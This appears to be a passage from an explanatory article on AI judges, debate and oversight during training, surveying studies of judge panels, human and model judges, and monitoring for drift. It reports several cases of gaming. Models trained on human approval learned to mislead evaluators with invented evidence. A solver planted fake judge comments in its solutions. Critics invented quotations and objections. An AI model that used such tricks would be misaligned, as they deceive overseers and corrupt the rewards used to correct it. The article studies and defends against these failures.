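Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the expert's answer, but more room to reason may also have contributed. In a later test with Google's Gemma-3-12B as the expert, the judge that solved problems itself had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored the shown answers had only 256 tokens. The finding fits Elasky and colleagues' observation that critics helped judges who kept working through the problem themselves.

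### Why a panel accepted the same mistakes

Adding judges was much less effective than making one judge answer first. Zhou put Qwen3-4B on a panel with Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After training, the panel still accepted 65% of wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the most favourable run. Llama alone accepted 57% in that run, so the other two judges added almost no protection. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77%.

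The judges make many of the same mistakes because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. In an invented example, half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but in this example they do so 36.5% of the time. If the expert learns to make every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Zhou proves more generally that making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false positive rate, as long as the judges share such a signal and an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

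When the expert was trained with the panel's unanimous acceptance as the reward, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. A judge that had played no part in the training also accepted the expert's new mistakes more often, and its false positive rate rose from 56% to 85%.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

A judge who answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake himself. This gives a simple limit, calculated over the problems that the expert gets wrong:

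false positive rate ≤ 1 − share of problems the judge solves correctly.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems on its own, so if it judged independently, its false positive rate could be at most about 0.07. With the rule, Zhou measured a rate of 0.012, well within this limit. When the judge was only told to solve the problem, the rate was 0.719, about ten times the limit, which shows that the expert's answer had influenced it.

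The limit offers little protection when the judge is weak. If he solves only 40% of the problems, he could accept up to 60% of wrong answers. He would accept fewer if his mistakes were scattered over many numbers, but he would also reject every right answer he failed to find himself. In a hidden-text test with two options, a judge who can only guess would accept half of both the right and the wrong answers, so the reward would favour neither. The rule keeps an expert from talking a judge out of something he could have worked out, but it doesn't close the knowledge gap.

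Zhou's experiment with programming problems fits this. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. The table shows how much the judge's approval of its picks exceeded the share that passed hidden tests.

| Judge | Scoring the program directly (points) | Committing to its own solution first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 23 |

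The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, and comparing programs with them slightly increased its overestimate. Two correct programs can also look different, so the judge could not just check for a match, as it could with a number. Essays and medical advice would be even harder to judge. Zhou leaves such open-ended answers for future work and suggests that a judge might commit to marking criteria or runnable tests instead.

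The main results come from small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, under conditions designed to produce many mistakes. Zhou suppressed the expert's reasoning by asking for only a final answer and a short trace. When the expert could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84%, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the expert's accuracy by only nine points. The overestimate can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so it stays small when the expert is usually right. Difficult tasks can cause the problem even when reasoning isn't restricted. On the programming problems, the smallest model reasoned freely, got 30% right, and overestimated its success by 27.5 points even before any selection. With Gemma as both expert and judge, training inflated the acceptance rate in only three of five runs.

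### People, models and votes

Participants in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had no practice as judges. Each saw a single debate or consultancy, and there was no hidden text. Of the 507 participants, 92 judged a debate on the question they had just answered. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong.

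Consultancy did not make its 80 judges more accurate. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with debaters.

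The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points. Among judges who began with a false belief about the topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

Combining votes gave the best results. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting gave the right answer in only two more groups (47 instead of 45), and most of the benefit came from the debate and from having three judges. These groups existed only in the analysis, and people who actually discussed the debate with one another were right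 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

Eight language models judged the same kinds of debates. The table covers the five proprietary models. For the last column, the researchers instructed each judge to start from a true or a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief (%) | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned beliefs (%) |
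|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 (significant) | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 (significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

All three smaller open models became less accurate after a debate. Gemma-3-4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

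Panels of models gained little. A majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Seven copies did no better. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority. If the panel was free to disagree, they gave in more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58% to 64%, but those judges also had different invented personalities, so the mixture of models may not be the reason. In both Carro and colleagues' study and Zhou's, extra judges helped little when they shared the same errors.

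### Can weaker models replace people?

In 2023 Bowman thought models were probably a good substitute for human judges during training. Carro and colleagues' results are a reason to check this for each judge and task, because debates that helped people often failed to help models and sometimes misled them.

Without assigned beliefs, all five models in the table ended well above the people's 57.6%, mainly because they already knew most of the answers. These results therefore do not show that people are better judges, and one of the models would have been a better source of answers to these particular questions. However, an asker setting up a reward needs a judge that can learn from the experts on questions it cannot answer from its own knowledge, and few of these models showed that ability.

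Khan and colleagues' model judges did show it, in debates about a story they couldn't see. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help a model more when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn a belief the model already holds. If so, a model might judge debates about a new document adequately but debates about a popular misconception poorly. The assigned beliefs are an imperfect test of this, because the models' instructions were to argue from a viewpoint but also to abandon it for good reasons.

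To save money, an asker could have people judge only a random sample of the model's cases, then compare the people's and the model's verdicts with ground truth where it exists. The sample should include wrong answers that the expert learned to write during training, because Zhou's judge looked far more reliable before the expert's training than after it.

### Teaching a model judge from experts

Many questions have no answer key, and the best available standard is what specialists think of an answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model judge on such opinions and tests it on AI answers about the news.

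The process begins with interviews of senior practitioners, who assess real AI answers and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales and examples. Other experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, then apply them separately to a set of answers, and the resulting labels are called the gold set. Engineers adjust the model judge until it agrees with the gold set about as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving. The standards stay fixed during this last stage so that the engineers can't redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

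Some of the standards are specific. For each source an answer cites, the judge decides which of six types it belongs to, such as scholarly or commercial, and whether a state controls the outlet. To assess neutrality, the judge first classifies the user's request. If the user asked for an argument for one side, an answer that gives one counts as neutral, and a refusal counts as a failure.

The table shows results on answers the engineers had set aside for testing. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the team wanted at least 0.67. The F1 score compares the judge with the experts' final labels.

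| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that were not neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two measures use different scales, so the 0.97 does not mean the judge was more reliable than the experts. Few outlets in the test were state-controlled, so a judge can score well on that category by correctly labeling the outlets that were not.

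Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build judges of source quality from a short description of the task. The judge based on expert standards had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 with the experts at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the agents received no labelled examples and only one chance to revise, while the engineers had a gold set to work from, so the labels may explain part of the difference. Even the expert-based judge was much weaker at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, with a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts.

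When experts disagree, a senior expert normally settles the label, and if they keep disagreeing, the team rewrites the standard. If the disagreement seems reasonable and deep, a larger group of experts decides, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that "Expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and that a different panel might have produced different labels. They are also affiliated with Forum AI, the organisation that developed the method, and they argue that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products. An outside test of the judge would therefore be stronger evidence than these results.

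Goldfarb and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman and Klein argue that it is trustworthy if the field has regular patterns and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback. An eye surgeon finds out how many of her patients have complications, but an editor who calls an article neutral may never get comparable feedback. A judge trained on the editor's opinions would inherit any mistakes that feedback might have corrected.

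A judge trained on surgeons' standards could learn to require complication rates and follow-up figures before accepting advice about laser surgery. Checking those figures is harder. Goldfarb and colleagues' judge for factual accuracy has to extract each claim and check it against outside evidence. It is at an earlier stage, and they have not yet published results for it.

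## Training the expert and watching for drift

Developers can only test a judge on answers that already exist, and training then changes the answers. Suppose a judge of advice about laser surgery accepts every wrong answer that cites an invented follow-up study, and 20% of other wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 100 cites such a study, the judge's false positive rate is about 21%. A test with 300 wrong answers would include about three of these citations, so the testers would probably miss the weakness. But a model in training tries many answers, and those with invented studies score higher, so it writes more of them. Once the model has drifted so far that 80% of its wrong answers cite an invented study, the false positive rate is 84%, although the judge hasn't changed.

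### Judges with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval has this effect. The reward in this training comes from a stand-in for human approval, such as a reward model, so a model might learn tricks that fool the stand-in but that people would spot at once. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the tricks would also fool people.

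For the reading task, Llama-2-7B read a story or article from QuALITY, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. For the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B received the reward if its program passed the two simplest of the problem's tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

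People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage but only three minutes per question. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The false positive rates in the table cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | False positive rate before training (%) | False positive rate after training (%) |
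|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely rose. With the reward in the first row, the readers misjudged 42.9% of answers before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

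Nobody had told the models to mislead. The reading model already invented evidence before training, but afterward the evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the evaluators relied on running tests they wrote, and its faulty programs often passed them all.

The researchers also used a probe on the model's activations to detect the wrong programs. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on this one. This is a reason to be cautious about the encouraging results with "quirky" models, whose errors were also deliberate.

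The models were small and are now old, and a reader with unlimited time would have caught many of the mistakes. Later experiments have mostly used AI judges, and some, including Zhou's, show the same pattern.

### Training debaters to win

If an opponent helps a judge see through bad arguments, having one during training might keep the expert from learning to make them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried this with Llama-3-8B and QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers let the debate continue from each one, noted how confident the judge was in that side at the end, and trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence. They didn't use the correct answers for this. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies and then left unchanged.

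The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with versions trained only to imitate existing debates. After similar training, consultants convinced the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, though the figures varied too much to be sure, and nearly all the quotes in their second speech repeated those in the first. The debaters' skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in the training. The correlation between a model's success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned to exploit some weaknesses specific to one judge.

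These models had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the experiment can't show whether training by debate improves a model's own answers.

### Rewarding answers that survive criticism

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Several of them had worked on the 2024 tests of weak judges. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, using the correct answers only to measure progress. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems. The team never retrained the judge. The model in training started slightly below the judge's accuracy but soon overtook it.

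In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, another copy of the model first wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and the critic split the reward according to the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This gave the critic an incentive to find errors, but also to invent them. Both roles shared one set of weights and kept learning throughout.

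| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

By these figures, debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the performance gap. That is a gain of only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Someone without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that loses little accuracy when run too long has a practical advantage that the table doesn't show.

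The solver without a critic learned crude tricks. It inserted comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% through training it did so about 90% of the time. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems to be flawed. The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could have spotted these changes by reading the transcripts. The plausible arguments in Wen and colleagues' study were much harder to spot this way.

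Tricks like these may also carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skills do. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the judge set the rewards, and it grew less when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions where hacking earns a higher reward could affect the model's answers to many others.

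The comparison has weaknesses. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. The researchers pooled four debate runs and compared them with three runs without a critic and one run with the correct answers. Their calculation also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes debate's lead look more certain than it is.

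In further experiments, the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to under fifty words. Hacking then came sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Instructing the solver to give wrong answers made little lasting difference, because right answers earned more reward and it learned to ignore the instruction. Nothing else the team tried worked as well. Hacking came faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it judged one at a time. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps also made matters worse.

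### Why the critics needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues then imposed limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critiques that went over. The limits did not apply to the critics' private reasoning. Training was stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critics became more aggressive and sometimes won too often.

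Even with a limit, only some critics pointed out genuine gaps, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the judge was weakened, critics often invented quotations from the solution. The usual instructions were to confirm a correct solution, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely did, because admitting that the solver was right lowered its reward.

In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because users will only see the solver's first answer and the developers discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The argument works only as long as false objections don't drown out true ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry that a word limit short enough to prevent hacking may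 keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A critic of a 200-page proof could easily need more than 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics on correct labels to find out what limited their performance. These critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

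According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up but got a less encouraging result. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A solver can still improve when harsh critics make the judge reject most right answers. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, for example, the solver still earns more reward by being right.

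Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an easier set of problems that their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could mostly solve before training, and they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both the solver and the critic still had a lot to learn. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The word limit may matter at least as much, since critics exploited the judge in Kenton and colleagues' own runs until the team introduced it. Both teams found that an unrestricted critic tends to hack the judge, so they disagree less than it first appears.

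It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from fixed critics and conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. But they cite another experiment that selected the best of many samples as a substitute for training. In that experiment, adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

### Learning more than the judge knows

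Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts, but a capable model might also learn from poor verdicts without inheriting all their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. They found that a strong model could outperform its weaker supervisor, though whether it does depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

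Suppose a supervisor decides whether patients are suitable for laser surgery and gets 80% of the cases right. If his mistakes are random and a student sees his labels for nine patients of each type, the majority label is right for 98% of the types, so the student can learn the correct pattern despite the mistakes. But suppose the supervisor is right about everyone except patients with thin corneas, who make up a fifth of the total and whom he always misjudges. He is still right 80% of the time, but more labels don't help, because a student who learns his pattern perfectly will also misjudge every patient with thin corneas.

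Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial mistakes. When the mistakes were easy to predict, the students copied them and hardly outperformed the supervisor. They could do much better when the mistakes were unpredictable and there was enough data.

A student may also know things that the supervisor doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues explain how a model that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from one that is right 70% of the time. They attribute the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. They tested this explanation on 12 pairs of models across 15 language tasks. By this account, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student can teach it less than the supervisor's accuracy suggests.

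Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out part of this mathematically. They measure errors as average squared distances from the truth and study students that learn in a linear way. In the simplest case,

student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can reproduce.

Two equally inaccurate supervisors can therefore differ in how well they train a student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisor's largest mistakes, because then it can't copy them.

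Li and Cai also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which of the two cases applies. In one example, a supervisor gives the same labels in two possible worlds, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. A modest number of correct labels can settle which supervisors to trust, and that number depends on how many distinctions remain unresolved rather than on the size of the student. These results are about linear learners, so they don't cover the full training of a large language model.

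*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds, in a different theoretical model, that if a student's original knowledge and the weak labels are both biased, blending them generally won't lead the student to the truth, however much data it has. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore treats the problem as deciding which labels to believe. It notes that students with weak supervisors still lag behind models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when new questions differ from the old ones.

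A judge without the relevant source makes the kind of mistakes that a student copies, because the same fact is missing every time. Reinforcement learning can also make even a rare mistake common in the training data, because the model can learn to give the answers that the judge gets wrong. In weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, the supervisor labels a fixed set of questions.

### When good judges are scarce

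For many tasks a good judge exists but doesn't have time to score every answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two tasks without an answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human specialist whose judgment defined quality.

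A judge built from the same model as the one in training did poorly alone. For stories, training on its rewards recovered 8% of the performance gap between the starting model and one trained directly on the specialist's scores. For plans, it recovered 39%. In both cases, the specialist's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even these results depended on the specialist checking regularly for the fall so that the researchers could stop training in time.

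Ye and Benton therefore had the specialist correct the cheap judge during training. In one version, they trained for 50 steps, then asked the specialist to score 100 new answers. If the average score had fallen noticeably, they stopped, collected written comments on the latest answers, and used them to rewrite the cheap judge's marking guide. They kept checking because they found the damage difficult to reverse.

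Better marking guides closed up to 35% of the gap for stories, with about 50 times fewer specialist judgments than direct training. For plans, the guides did no better than the original cheap judge. Fine-tuning the cheap judge on the specialist's full written assessments closed about 80% of the gap for stories with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training, and the whole gap with three times fewer. For plans, it closed the whole gap with ten times fewer.

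The comments were more useful than the scores. For stories, a judge trained only on the specialist's scores lasted fewer than 200 steps after each update before the writer began to exploit it, even with as much data as the most successful version. A judge trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. An asker with limited specialist time may therefore gain more from a paragraph explaining what is wrong with an answer than from a score out of 100.

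Ye and Benton used no human participants and ran each method only once or twice. Their specialist was also more capable than the model being trained, so the experiment addresses cases where judgments are scarce, not cases where the judge can't follow the answer.

### What to measure during training

All of these experiments could detect drift because somebody had correct answers, or a better judge, to compare with the rewards. An asker can do the same with a monitoring procedure:

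1. Before training, set aside questions with reliable answers. Neither the expert nor the judge may train on them.
2. At regular intervals, have the current expert answer these questions and the judge score them exactly as in training, including any critique.
3. Record the average reward, the expert's accuracy, the judge's false positive rate, and the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones.
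4. If the reward rises while accuracy stalls and the judge gets worse, stop and go back to a version of the expert from before the change.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well the judge's yes-or-no verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement. With TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected,

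MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In an invented case, an expert answers 1,000 monitoring questions at two points in training and gets 700 right and 300 wrong each time.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 700) | 630 | 680 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 300) | 90 | 210 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
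| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The earlier coefficient is (630 × 210 − 90 × 70) / √(720 × 700 × 300 × 280), or about 0.61. Someone who watched only the reward would think the expert had improved a great deal, when it had learned to make its wrong answers convincing. By the acceptance formula, each extra point of accuracy raised acceptance by 0.60 points earlier but only 0.27 later, so the incentive to start improving is also weaker.

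The false positive rate alone would miss drift toward rejecting right answers. Suppose a critic learns to make the judge reject more answers, so that the judge accepts only 350 of the 700 right answers and 30 of the 300 wrong ones. The false positive rate has fallen to 0.10, which looks excellent, but the coefficient is 0.38. Kenton and colleagues used the coefficient because it reflects both kinds of drift, and they defined reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the coefficient during training.

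The coefficient can also fall because the expert has improved. If the judge still accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the expert now got 950 of its 1,000 answers right, the coefficient would drop from 0.61 to 0.39. The judge would be no easier to fool, so the asker should check whether either acceptance rate has changed before raising an alarm.

The monitoring set needs enough wrong answers to measure these rates. With 300 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 30% has a margin of error of about five points. With 50, the margin is about 13 points. A very accurate expert gives few wrong answers, so its asker needs more questions or harder ones. Keeping a second labelled set for the end also helps, because an asker who picks the best of many versions by their scores on the monitoring set will tend to pick one that was partly lucky.

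### When there is no labelled set

Many of the questions people most want to ask an expert have no agreed answers, so no labelled set exists for them. The closest substitute is a small number of careful judgments, collected again as the expert's answers change. To collect them, the asker can draw a random sample of the latest answers and give a reviewer the sources and far more time than the judge had in training. A quick check now and then is not enough. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few answers are also human, so answers that fool the evaluators may fool them too.

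Ye and Benton tracked the correlation between the cheap judge's scores and the specialist's. Among similar versions of the cheap judge, the one with the higher correlation usually gave better results. But the specialist's scores sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation precisely took around a thousand specialist judgments, while checking whether the average score had fallen took only a hundred.

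Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating a more powerful model's answers as correct and training with a smaller expert and judge. The powerful model must play no part in the training, or the expert could learn to exploit it too. Researchers could then test debate on questions of taste or open-ended research, but they couldn't detect mistakes that the powerful model also makes. The method also can't be used to test the most capable expert available, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

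A second judge of similar ability is a weaker check. If it stops agreeing with the judge used in training, the expert has probably learned to exploit that particular judge, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael's consultants apparently did. Continued agreement is less informative, because Zhou's expert also got better at fooling a judge that wasn't used in its training.

An asker can also check the transcripts for warning signs, such as answers that address the judge, critiques full of capital letters and explanations from the judge that keep getting shorter. None of these signs proves that the answers are wrong, and an expert that has learned subtler methods may show none of them.

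An asker can also rehearse the procedure on a related task with known answers, using the same models, rewards and length of training. If the judge fails after 500 training steps in the rehearsal, trusting it for 5,000 on the real questions would be reckless. A successful rehearsal is weaker evidence than a failed one, since Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning in subjective fields than in mathematics.
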